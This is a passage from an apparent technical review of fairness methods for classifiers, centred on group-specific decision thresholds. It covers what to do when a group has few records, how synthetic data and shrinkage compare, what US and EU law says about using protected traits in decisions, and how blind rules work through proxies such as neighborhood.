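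Favoring the smaller group made the disparity worse. The rule in effect uses a cut-off of 0.4 for a disadvantaged group and 0.6 for the other, and McConvey and colleagues had set it to treat the smallest group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group but already had the higher acceptance rate, so the gap grew from 16 to 21 points. When the researchers instead favored the group with the lower acceptance rate, the gap shrank to 8.6 points, but the share of unsuccessful domestic students who went unflagged rose from 43.8 to 49.9 percent. The formulas for the optimal thresholds avoid favoring the wrong group because they use the measured disparity to determine which group's threshold to lower.

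None of these methods much helped students whose gender the college had recorded as neither male nor female, or had not recorded. The test data contained 42 such students, and the reported rates imply that 18 succeeded. All three rules raised this group's true positive rate from 66.7 to 72.2 percent by correctly classifying 13 of the 18 instead of 12.

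## What helps when one group has few records?

In the two-group example, only about 80 of the lender's 1,000 records come from minority members who repaid. The lender can offer a weaker guarantee, use each record more efficiently, make stronger assumptions about the scores, alter the training data, use data from the larger group, or collect more records.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Li, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *FaiREE*, give an algorithm that keeps the disparity below a chosen limit with a chosen probability, whatever the distribution of the scores. For equal opportunity it works as follows:

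1. Score a set of held-out records with an existing model, and sort the scores within each combination of group and outcome.
2. Form pairs of thresholds, taking one repayer's score from each group. For each pair, calculate the probability that the true positive rates of new applicants will differ by more than the limit. Keep the pairs for which it is at most, say, 5 percent.
3. Estimate the error rate of each remaining pair and use the most accurate.

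The second step does not require knowing the distribution because it uses only the ranks of the scores (order statistics). If the lender sets the minority's threshold at the 22nd lowest of 80 repayers' scores, on average 73 percent of all minority repayers score above it. In 95 percent of samples, that share lies between about 63 and 82 percent. These figures depend only on the numbers 22 and 80, provided that the scores vary continuously and the 80 people are a random sample.

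With too few records, no pair passes the second step. Suppose the lender takes the highest repayer's score in each group as that group's threshold. More than 5 percent of a group's repayers can score above it only if all n held-out repayers came from the lower 95 percent, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. At n = 72 this is 2.5 percent. The chance that either group exceeds 5 percent is then at most 5 percent, and the gap can't exceed 5 points unless one of them does. In general, a pair is sure to exist if each group has at least

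ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − α)

held-out repayers, where α is the limit and δ the permitted chance of exceeding it.

But with the pair of thresholds that this minimum guarantees, the lender refuses almost everyone, and accepting almost everyone would work equally well. The table shows what a lender with 80 minority and 400 majority repayers could do in the two-group example if it knew η and wanted to be 95 percent sure of meeting the limit.

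| Limit on the gap (points) | Repayers each group needs, by the formula | Share of repayers the best permitted rule accepts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 183 | no permitted rule | |
| 5 | 72 | about 95% | 35% |
| 10 | 36 | about 78% | 26.2% |

The best rule under exact equal opportunity accepts 73 percent of repayers and has an error rate of 25.96 percent. So a 10-point limit adds almost no error, while under a 5-point limit the lender has to accept nearly everybody.

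Li and colleagues also report that demographic parity within 5 points requires 72 people in each group, whatever their outcomes, while equalized odds requires 86 people in each of the four combinations of group and outcome.

The algorithm for equal opportunity was tested on simulated data with 1,000 records and 60 features, where the minority group made up 30 percent of the records. It was compared with FairBayes, which applies the threshold formulas directly.

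| Limit (points) | FairBayes: gap exceeded in 5% of runs | FairBayes: accuracy | FaiREE: gap exceeded in 5% of runs | FaiREE: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 26.5 | 66.3% | 7.3 | 62.1% |
| 12 | 29.7 | 65.6% | 11.5 | 65.7% |
| 16 | 31.6 | 64.6% | 15.7 | 66.9% |

FaiREE stayed within every limit, but at 8 points its accuracy was barely above the 61 percent that a lender would get by giving everyone the same decision. FairBayes became less accurate as the limit loosened, which can't happen with correct scores, so the comparison probably reflects poor estimates of η as much as the thresholds.

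On the Adult income data, which has over 45,000 records, guaranteeing equal opportunity with FaiREE lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Guaranteeing equalized odds to within 7 points lowered accuracy to 51 percent, while predicting that nobody has a high income would be right about 76 percent of the time. This is probably because one threshold per group can rarely equalize both error rates without accepting or refusing nearly everyone.

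### Asking for less

A lender can reduce the number of records it needs by tolerating a larger gap, as the first table shows. It can also guarantee a minimum true positive rate for every group instead of limiting the gap, which Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025), in *OxEnsemble*, prefer for medical diagnosis. A model that never diagnoses anyone satisfies equal opportunity because its true positive rate is zero in every group, but it fails any minimum above zero.

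To be 95 percent sure that a group's true positive rate is at least k, the rate measured on m held-out positives must be at least about

k + 1.645 × √(k(1 − k)/m).

An added term accounts for the limited size of the test set and disappears when the test covers the whole population. If the lender wants at least 70 percent of minority repayers to get loans, it must accept 78 percent of the 80 minority repayers in its held-out records. In the two-group example, that takes a minority threshold of about 0.37. If the majority's threshold stays at 0.5, the error rate is 26.2 percent. The guarantee doesn't use the majority's records, so their sampling error doesn't affect it. The lender still has to choose the minimum, and the groups' rates may differ considerably above it.

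### Using held-out records more than once

Thresholds fitted on training records can fail badly when the model has memorized those records, as Narla found with random forests. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *OxonFair*, present a toolkit that instead tries a grid of group thresholds on held-out records and keeps the combination that scores best on a chosen objective, such as accuracy, within a chosen fairness limit. They compared it with an in-processing method from Fairlearn that works on the training records.

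| Model and data | Fairlearn: gap in true positive rates, training → test | OxonFair: gap, held-out → test | Test accuracy, Fairlearn and OxonFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, Adult | 0 → 8.8 | 2.0 → 1.1 | 81%, 81% |
| Random forest, Adult | 0 → 7.5 | 1.6 → 3.3 | 86%, 86% |
| XGBoost, heart attack records | 0 → 11.8 | 0.6 → 2.9 | 89%, 87% |

Held-out records remove the error from memorization but not the sampling error. Delaney and colleagues also trained models to detect hate speech in tweets and limited the gap between men and women to 5 points on the held-out tweets. Of the six versions they report, five exceeded the limit on the test data, one with a gap of 13 points. The three versions that used each person's recorded gender instead of an estimate from the text were not reliably better. The researchers conclude that the shortage of positive examples was the main obstacle.

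Setting thresholds only on held-out records also makes the thresholds less precise, especially for the smallest group. If the lender holds out only 200 of its 1,000 records for this purpose, the remaining gap under demographic parity has a standard error of 8.8 points. The lender could instead divide the records into five parts, train five models that each leave out a different part, and set each model's thresholds on the part it left out. Every record then helps set a threshold once. If the five models gave similar scores, averaging their thresholds would reduce the standard error to about 4 points, as if the lender had used all 1,000 records.

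Rystrøm and colleagues apply this idea to medical images. They train 21 classifiers on one shared image network, adjust each one's decisions using the records it didn't train on, and let the classifiers vote. They prove that the vote preserves a minimum true positive rate if, among each group's positives, the classifiers are more often confidently right than confidently wrong. The guarantee for equal opportunity is weaker, because voting may help one group more than another.

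Their hardest test used photographs of skin conditions, with only 60 positive cases in the smallest group. They required minimum true positive rates from 50 to 100 percent and averaged the best accuracy at each level. The voting method scored 67.7 percent, compared with 57.0 for a vote without fairness constraints and 51.3 for an ordinary network. It led by less on a second set of skin images, scoring 71.1 percent against 69.8 for the unconstrained vote and 67.9 for OxonFair. Part of the gain there came from combining many models, since the unconstrained vote also beat OxonFair.

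### Does fairness during training avoid the shortage?

In-processing, which trains the model for fairness, also works less well when one group has few records. The lender has no thresholds to estimate, but the fairness penalty is computed by comparing the groups on a set of records, and the comparison is poor when that set is small.

Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) tested this in *FRAPPÉ* with MinDiff, the in-processing method that penalizes differences between the groups' scores. They used the Adult data but kept the sex labels for only 0.1 percent of the training records, which would be about 30 people in a training set of the usual size. The model could still learn to predict income from all the records. During training, the measured gap in error rates soon vanished, but the gap on test data kept growing.

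Stopping training early limited the damage to fairness but also made predictions worse. At this level of labeling, MinDiff was hardly better than taking an ordinary model and giving the favorable outcome to a random share of people.

FRAPPÉ applies the same penalty after training, by keeping the finished model and learning a small correction to its scores. One part of the training objective keeps the corrected scores close to the originals, which requires neither outcomes nor group labels. Only the penalty uses the few labeled records. With all the labels, the two approaches performed alike, and Ţifrea and colleagues prove that the two objectives are equivalent for simple models such as logistic regression. With 0.1 percent of the labels, the correction gave gaps as small as MinDiff's and clearly fewer errors, even without early stopping. Ţifrea and colleagues suggest that separating the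 two tasks makes it easier to prevent overfitting in each.

So in-processing is also affected by the shortage of records. It can be affected more than post-processing, but the evidence for this is one experiment on one data set, which the researchers call a proof of concept. They compared FRAPPÉ with MinDiff and the random rule, not with group thresholds. FRAPPÉ's correction depends on all of a person's features, so the result doesn't show that two thresholds fitted on 30 people would work.

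### Replacing counts with curves

The lender can also get more from a small sample by assuming its scores follow a smooth curve. *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* (Jang, Shi and Wang, 2021) fits a curve to the scores in each combination of group and outcome. The method, GSTAR, calculates the error rates for any thresholds from these curves and adjusts the thresholds step by step to reduce a weighted sum of error and unfairness.

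If a group's scores follow a bell curve, the lender can estimate the share of people above a threshold from the mean and spread of the scores instead of counting those people. For a threshold near the middle of the curve, this makes the standard error about a fifth smaller, as if the lender had 57 percent more records. If the scores follow a different shape, the estimate is biased, and more records don't remove the bias.

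In a test on celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict whether people had been labeled attractive, GSTAR cut the gap between men and women in true positive rates from 28.2 to 1.8 points and the gap in false positive rates from 23.5 to 1.4 points. Accuracy fell by 2.2 points. But Jang and colleagues report that the method makes mistakes when a data set is so imbalanced that too few records remain to fit the curves, or when a model's predictions are so certain that its scores bunch together at a few values. GSTAR needs four curves, one for each combination of group and outcome, so the rarest combination limits it, just as it limits methods that count records.

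### Changing the training data

Developers often try to correct a shortage before training, most simply by duplicating the small group's records. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) does this with the COMPAS data until every combination of age, gender and ethnicity has at least 30 records, which strengthens a fairness penalty for the smallest groups. Duplicates give a group more weight in training but add no new information. If the lender copied 50 minority records 20 times and set thresholds on the copies, it would get the same thresholds with the same sampling error. The usual formula, applied to the copies, would give less than a quarter of the true error.

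Undersampling discards majority records instead. In the worst case this does little harm when the aim is to learn η, as Chatterji and colleagues proved for groups with little overlap. But it is a poor way to choose thresholds, because reducing the majority from 800 records to 200 raises the standard error of the remaining gap from 3.9 to 5.0 points. Reweighting keeps every record and performed well in the experiments of Sharma, Deshpande and Shah when positives were missing, but it can't make 80 repayers as informative as 400 either.

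Synthetic records look more promising because they are new. SMOTE creates them by interpolating between similar real records, and CT-GAN trains a neural network to generate records that resemble the real ones. Gittlin (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation*, compared both with group-specific thresholds on two data sets: 30,000 credit card customers, grouped by sex, and the Adult data, grouped by race. The rarer outcome made up 22 and 24 percent of the records. Gittlin tested seven kinds of model and chose thresholds on held-out records with OxonFair to maximize balanced accuracy. The results for one type of gradient boosting were:

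| Training data and thresholds | Credit: balanced accuracy | Credit: worse-off group | Adult: balanced accuracy | Adult: worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, single threshold | 0.657 | 0.655 | 0.796 | 0.725 |
| SMOTE, single threshold | 0.674 | 0.672 | 0.802 | 0.774 |
| CT-GAN, single threshold | 0.656 | 0.654 | 0.800 | 0.734 |
| Original, group thresholds | 0.709 | 0.704 | 0.836 | 0.753 |
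| SMOTE, group thresholds | 0.676 | 0.672 | 0.824 | 0.729 |
| CT-GAN, group thresholds | 0.706 | 0.699 | 0.835 | 0.760 |

Group thresholds on the original data gave higher balanced accuracy than SMOTE with a single threshold in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and data. Using synthetic records together with group thresholds usually brought little or no further gain. But for the worse-off group in the Adult data, SMOTE alone did better for three of the seven models. In the table, adding group thresholds to the SMOTE data lowered that group's score from 0.774 to 0.729. The result was the same when Gittlin chose the thresholds to maximize the worse-off group's score on held-out records, so the best thresholds for those records were not the best for new ones.

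The comparison is small, and it doesn't isolate the effect of separate thresholds because Gittlin did not report results for a single threshold for all groups tuned for balanced accuracy. Such a threshold alone can raise that measure a lot when one outcome is rare. The study also measured accuracy within groups, not the gap between their acceptance or error rates. Its groups were fairly large, its class imbalance was only about four to one, and the CT-GAN network was trained for only five passes through the data. Gittlin suggests that synthetic records might do better under extreme imbalance.

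In text experiments by Delaney and colleagues, true positive rates for men and women in the hate speech data differed by 21.4 points without any intervention. Resampling the smaller groups to the size of the largest reduced the gap to 19.1 points, and generating extra sentences by swapping words such as "he" and "she" reduced it to 16.0. Thresholds for estimated groups reduced it to between 2.1 and 8.5 points, depending on the objective, but lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points. In a second data set, on toxic comments that mention religion, resampling and word swapping both widened the gap, and thresholds narrowed it.

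### Shrinking thresholds toward a common one

Some software needs a fallback for groups that are too small to tune. In one method that McConvey and colleagues tested on college students, any group with fewer than 20 records got the negative prediction for all its members. A more sensible fallback is the threshold that everyone else gets, and a lender can move toward it gradually:

group's threshold = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × common threshold, where w = n/(n + λ).

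Here n is the number of records from the group, and λ is the number at which the two estimates get equal weight. *SKILL.nb* (2026) uses this formula to set thresholds in software for AI agents, though not to make decisions fair.

Shrinkage of this kind reduces noise but adds bias. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives the condition for complete pooling to beat a separate estimate: the squared distance between the group's true value and the common one must be smaller than the variance of the separate estimate. In the two-group example, a common threshold of 1/2 leaves a gap of 12.5 points in acceptance rates. With 800 majority records, separate thresholds have a standard error that large only with about 16 or fewer minority records.

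Partial shrinkage helps a little above that number. With 50 minority records, the best weight on the separate thresholds is about 0.74, which reduces the typical remaining gap from 7.3 to 6.3 points. But the remaining gap is on average 3 points at the minority's expense, because shrinking toward a common threshold undoes part of the correction. With 200 minority records, the typical gap falls only from 3.9 to 3.8 points. The lender also can't calculate the best weight unless it knows the true gap.

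Rafe and Das (2026) tested the formula with λ = 50 in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*. Their models predicted how Americans would answer a five-level question about the effect of AI, rather than making yes-or-no decisions. Each prediction was a set of answers that should contain the real one 90 percent of the time, and a threshold determined which answers went into the set. Rafe and Das divided 4,591 people into 12 groups by race and education, with 32 to 355 records per group for choosing thresholds. They measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest share of sets containing the real answer, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

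| Model | Common threshold | Separate thresholds | Shrunken thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.3 |
| Neural network | 13.0 | 15.3 | 13.7 |
| Ordered logistic regression | 15.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| Overall answer frequencies only | 13.8 | 10.9 | 10.5 |

Shrunken thresholds beat separate ones for all four models, and a common threshold for three of them. The differences are hard to interpret because the test groups were also small. Even if every group had a true rate of 90 percent, the measured gap among 12 groups of these sizes would average more than 10 points. Results for single groups are clearer. Among Black college graduates, who had 45 records for choosing a threshold, XGBoost's sets were right 86.7 percent of the time with a common threshold, 92.5 percent with a separate one and 89.5 percent with a shrunken one.

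Pooling has better support as a way to measure a model's performance in small groups. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) combines each group's own results with a prediction from a statistical model, which gives more precise estimates than either alone. In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020), sharing information between groups when calibrating scores made little difference in most cases but prevented occasional very large errors. Better measurements should lead to better thresholds, but neither paper sets any.

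### Collecting more minority records

More minority records reduce the error in both η and the thresholds. When the groups barely overlap, only minority records lower Chatterji and colleagues' bound on the error in learning η. For thresholds, majority records also matter once minority records are no longer scarce. Suppose the lender wants to be 95 percent sure that the true positive rates differ by at most 5 points, without moving away from the most accurate fair rule. It needs about 610 held-out repayers from each group, which takes roughly 1,500 minority records and 1,200 majority records. If it kept its 400 majority repayers and added records only from the minority, it would need about 3,150 minority records.

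Records without outcomes are often easier to get and are enough to tune a fixed model for demographic parity. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) uses outside records, such as those of patients in the same health system who never received a risk score, to estimate the probability that a person belongs to a small subgroup. It combines a model trained on the outside records with one trained on the study's own, and chooses the weight that predicts best. The outside records therefore get little or no weight when the two populations differ.

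New records also have to represent the applicants to whom the thresholds will apply, unless the lender knows how the sample is biased and can correct for it. Delaney and colleagues add that a lack of data about a group makes unfairness toward that group hard to detect with any toolkit. With 20 held-out repayers from a group, a true positive rate near 73 percent has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a lender could easily miss a 10-point gap between groups.

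## What if the group may not be used in the decision?

To apply group-specific thresholds, a decision maker must know each person's group when it makes the decision. It may not know, because it never asked or because people declined to answer. Even if it does know, the law may forbid using the group in the decision.

### Hiring in the United States

In 1991, Congress amended federal employment law to make it unlawful to "use different cutoff scores for" employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 2000e–2*, doesn't cover age. It also bans adjusting the scores on those grounds, so an employer can't add points to one group's scores and then apply a single cutoff, which would lead to the same decisions as two cutoffs. It makes no exception for an employer who wants to reduce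 a disparity, or whose test underpredicts one group's performance.

Another part of the same section lets applicants challenge a test because of its effects (disparate-impact liability). An employer is liable if its test disproportionately excludes one of these groups and it can't show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. So an employer with a single cutoff may be liable for the disparity but can't use separate cutoffs to remove it. It can still choose a different test or change the cutoff for everyone.

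In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, including those in this section. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. The order reduces federal pressure on employers to narrow disparities but doesn't change the ban on separate cutoffs.

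### Consumer credit in the United States

Lenders face a similar ban under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A creditor may not consider race, color, religion, national origin or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended the regulation in April 2026 but did not change this provision.

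Creditors may not even ask for an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, with a few exceptions, according to the examination manual that the bureau issued in July, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026). One exception is monitoring of mortgage lending, so a mortgage lender may have each applicant's group on file and still have to ignore it when deciding. A statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor if age doesn't count against elderly applicants, and any creditor may favor elderly applicants. Neither exception clearly covers the lower threshold for people under 25 that fairness would require in the German credit data.

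The amendments in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) also state that the act does not recognize disparate-impact claims, reversing a position that dated from the 1970s. They bar for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, which lenders had been able to design for disadvantaged groups.

Four organizations, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, sued in May 2026 to overturn the rule. They did not ask the court to suspend it during the case, so it took effect on July 21, according to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The parties are due to file arguments until January 12, 2027. Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 allows disparate-impact claims. But even if the plaintiffs win, separate thresholds by race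 or sex will remain unlawful, because the ban on considering those traits doesn't depend on the rule.

### Sensitive data in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act restricts the data a developer can use to correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026 and inserted a new Article 4a, which covers what EU data protection law calls special categories of personal data. These include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation (see the notes to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a*), but not sex or age.

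Providers of high-risk AI systems may process such data to the extent "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The amendment extended this permission to the organizations that use those systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems. All of them must meet six conditions:

- No other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would do the job.
- Technical limits prevent re-use, and the data have strong security and privacy protection, such as pseudonyms.
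- Only authorized people have access, under documented controls.
- No other party receives the data.
- The holder deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

These conditions fit a lender that tunes thresholds once on past records. They fit less well with a rule that needs every new applicant's ethnic origin, and the article doesn't mention using the data in individual decisions. The deletion requirement also worsens the shortage of records, because a lender can't easily accumulate a small group's data over several years. Article 4a doesn't settle whether EU equality law permits different thresholds for different groups.

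### Same risk, different answer

Apart from the law, there is a moral objection to separate thresholds. Under demographic parity in the two-group example, a minority applicant with a 0.45 chance of repaying gets a loan, and a majority applicant with the same chance does not. The lender expects to lose the same amount on either loan. It can't justify the difference as correcting a biased score, because 0.45 is the true probability in this example. The decisions differ because of the applicants' groups, not anything they did, and the refused applicant can't change that.

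Of 1,000 applicants, 83 majority members have probabilities between the two thresholds, and each would get a loan if they belonged to the minority. Executive Order 14281 contains a general form of this objection, that people should be "treated as individuals, not components of a particular race or group". The rule also doesn't clearly benefit everyone it favors. It accepts about 21 minority members whom a single threshold would refuse, and about 11 of them will default.

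But a single threshold also treats similar people differently. Among applicants who would repay a loan in full, it accepts 75 percent of the majority and 61 percent of the minority.

This can happen even when the groups are equally reliable. In the earlier example, the two groups had the same average risk, but one group's probabilities ran from 0 to 1 and the other's from 0.25 to 0.75, as they might if the lender knew little about the second group. If these are probabilities of repaying, a single threshold of 0.7 accepts 51 percent of the first group's repayers and 14.5 percent of the second's. An applicant's η would change if the lender learned more about them, so whether two applicants have "the same risk" depends partly on what the lender knows.

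The objection is about people who look the same to the lender, while the reply is about people who would behave the same if they got a loan. The reply is stronger when the gap comes from poor information about one group, as in the second example, because a single threshold then denies loans to reliable people the lender knows too little about. It is weaker when the groups differ in their chances of repaying. Because the reply concerns people who would repay, it supports equal opportunity rather than demographic parity. Better information about the smaller group would reduce the conflict.

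The objection is stronger when the thresholds must be estimated. The two thresholds in the example differ by 0.104, but a lender with 1,000 records estimates that difference with a standard error of about 0.033, even if it knows η. Some people with the same risk would therefore get different decisions because of sampling error, which no fairness criterion justifies.

### Shifting the threshold person by person

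A lender that can't use the group can still look for the most accurate rule that equalizes acceptance rates, but its decision f can depend only on the features x. In the earlier derivation, the true probability η and the weight w, which is the effect of one acceptance on the disparity, both depended on the group. Since f is the same for everyone with the same features, only the averages of η and w among those people matter.

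Let η(x) be the share of all people with features x who would repay, and m(x) the share of them who belong to the minority, group 0. Accepting a majority member raises the disparity by 1/p₁, and accepting a minority member lowers it by 1/p₀. The average effect among people with features x is

(1 − m)/p₁ − m/p₀ = (p₀ − m)/(p₀p₁),

where the simplification uses p₀ + p₁ = 1. With a price t on the disparity, as before, the lender maximizes

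E[f × (2η − 1 − t × (p₀ − m)/(p₀p₁))].

Each set of features again contributes its own term, so the lender should accept exactly the people for whom

η(x) > 1/2 − t × (m(x) − p₀)/(2p₀p₁).

The threshold is below 1/2 for people whose features make them more likely than the average person to belong to the minority, and above 1/2 for everyone else. If the features fully determine the group, m is always 0 or 1 and the formula gives the two group thresholds. Menon and Williamson's rule for this case has the same form. For equal opportunity, the lender needs, for each group, the probability that a person with features x belongs to it and would repay.

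### What blindness costs

Suppose the lender in the two-group example sees each applicant's η and neighborhood. At every level of η, 90 percent of the majority live in the north of the city and 90 percent of the minority live in the south. Where someone lives has no other connection with repayment. Among people with η below 0.8, the minority makes up 74 percent of those in the south and 3 percent of those in the north. The best blind rule has a threshold of 0.401 in the south and 0.531 in the north. These thresholds accept 48.2 percent of each group.

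| What the lender sees besides η | Price t | Who gets a loan | Added error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 0.033 | Minority above 0.417, majority above 0.521 | 0.21 |
| A neighborhood that matches the group for 90% of people | 0.059 | South above 0.401, north above 0.531 | 0.37 |
| A neighborhood that matches the group for 70% of people | 0.260 | South above 0.320, north above 0.566 | 1.62 |
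| Nothing | 0.649 | Everyone from 0.423 to 0.8, and everyone above 0.906 | 6.59 |

The last row is correct, even though it has the lender refuse 85 of the safest applicants in every 1,000. Only majority members in this population have probabilities above 0.8, so refusing applicants with very high scores lowers the majority's acceptance rate without affecting the minority's. A lender that can see the group never needs to do this under demographic parity. Tolerating a gap of 5 points would still add 3.5 points of error, compared with 0.08 when the lender can use the group.

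The moral objection still applies to the blind rule. When 90 percent of each group lives in its own neighborhood, a southern applicant with a 0.45 chance of repaying gets a loan and a northern applicant with a 0.52 chance doesn't. The rule also misses some of the people it is meant to help. Of the 200 minority members in a population of 1,000, the 20 who live in the north face a higher threshold than they would without any fairness requirement, while 80 majority members in the south face a lower one.

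The blind rule's legal position is also doubtful. The CFPB's 2026 commentary on Regulation B permits neutral criteria unless a lender deliberately uses them as stand-ins for protected characteristics, to help or harm people who have those characteristics. A threshold that falls as the estimated probability of belonging to a minority rises seems to fit that description. Training a model with a fairness penalty looks different because it uses the group only during training, but if such a model reached the best possible accuracy under parity without using the group in its decisions, it would make the same decisions as the blind rule.

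### The bias score

*Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification* (Chen, Klochkov and Liu, 2024) turns the blind rule into a correction to an existing model. The method starts from the most accurate decision for each person and calculates a bias score, which is the disparity that reversing the decision would remove, divided by the expected errors the reversal would add. The lender reverses the decisions with the highest scores until the disparity is small enough.

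For a southern applicant with a 0.42 chance of repaying, accepting instead of refusing removes 3.36 units of disparity and adds 0.16 expected errors, so the score is 3.36/0.16 = 21. The cut-off under exact parity is 1/t, or 17, so the applicant gets the loan. A southern applicant with a 0.40 chance scores 16.8 and is refused.

The lender has one number to tune for demographic parity or equal opportunity, and two for equalized odds. On the Adult, COMPAS and CelebA data, the method did as well as or better than the in-processing and post-processing methods Chen and colleagues compared it with, without using the group when making decisions. Leaving out the group probably makes little difference on two of these data sets, though, because sex can usually be inferred from the faces in CelebA, and the Adult records include whether someone is a husband or a wife.

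*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* extends the theory to several characteristics at once, whether or not the decision may use them. The threshold shifts by a weighted sum of the probabilities that a person belongs to each combination of characteristics, such as each pairing of sex and race. Its methods compared favorably with existing ones in experiments. But with two sexes and four racial groups, exact parity across all eight combinations requires setting seven parameters, instead of the one needed for two groups, and the smallest combination may have only a few records.

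### Learning group membership from the same records

A blind lender still needs to know the group of some past applicants to estimate m(x) and tune t. Hou and Zhang proved that a rule can meet its guarantee on the disparity without using a new applicant's group. Blindness does reduce accuracy, because the lender has to estimate m(x) as well as η(x). Hou and Zhang's method still comes within logarithmic factors of the best accuracy that any method can guarantee.

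One reason that blindness hurts accuracy when records are scarce is that it raises t, the most error that removing one point of the gap can add. Suppose a lender may leave a gap of 4 points but aims for zero, because 4 points is roughly the standard error of the gap with 1,000 records. Aiming for zero adds at most 4t points of error, which is 0.13 points if the lender knows the group, 0.24 with the 90 percent neighborhoods, 1.0 with the 70 percent ones and 2.6 with η alone.

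Errors in m have a similar effect. In the example, an error of δ in m moves a person's threshold by 3.125 × t × δ. If a neighborhood supplies 10 records, 2 of them from the minority, its measured minority share has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. An error of that size shifts the threshold by 0.02 when t is 0.059 and by 0.10 when t is 0.26. So when the features carry little information about the group, m is hard to learn and errors in it also move the threshold further.

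Those mistakes mainly reduce accuracy. If the estimates contain some information about the group, the lender can still raise t until the acceptance rates match on held-out records, and the remaining gap then has the usual sampling error. In the hate speech experiments by Delaney and colleagues, estimated membership did about as well as recorded membership.

Estimating m(x) is the same kind of statistical problem as estimating η(x), so it also takes many more records as the number of features grows. But it doesn't require outcomes, so a mortgage lender can use every applicant whose group it has recorded, including those it refused. A census can also supply the share of each group in a neighborhood, but that share describes all residents, and loan applicants may differ from them.
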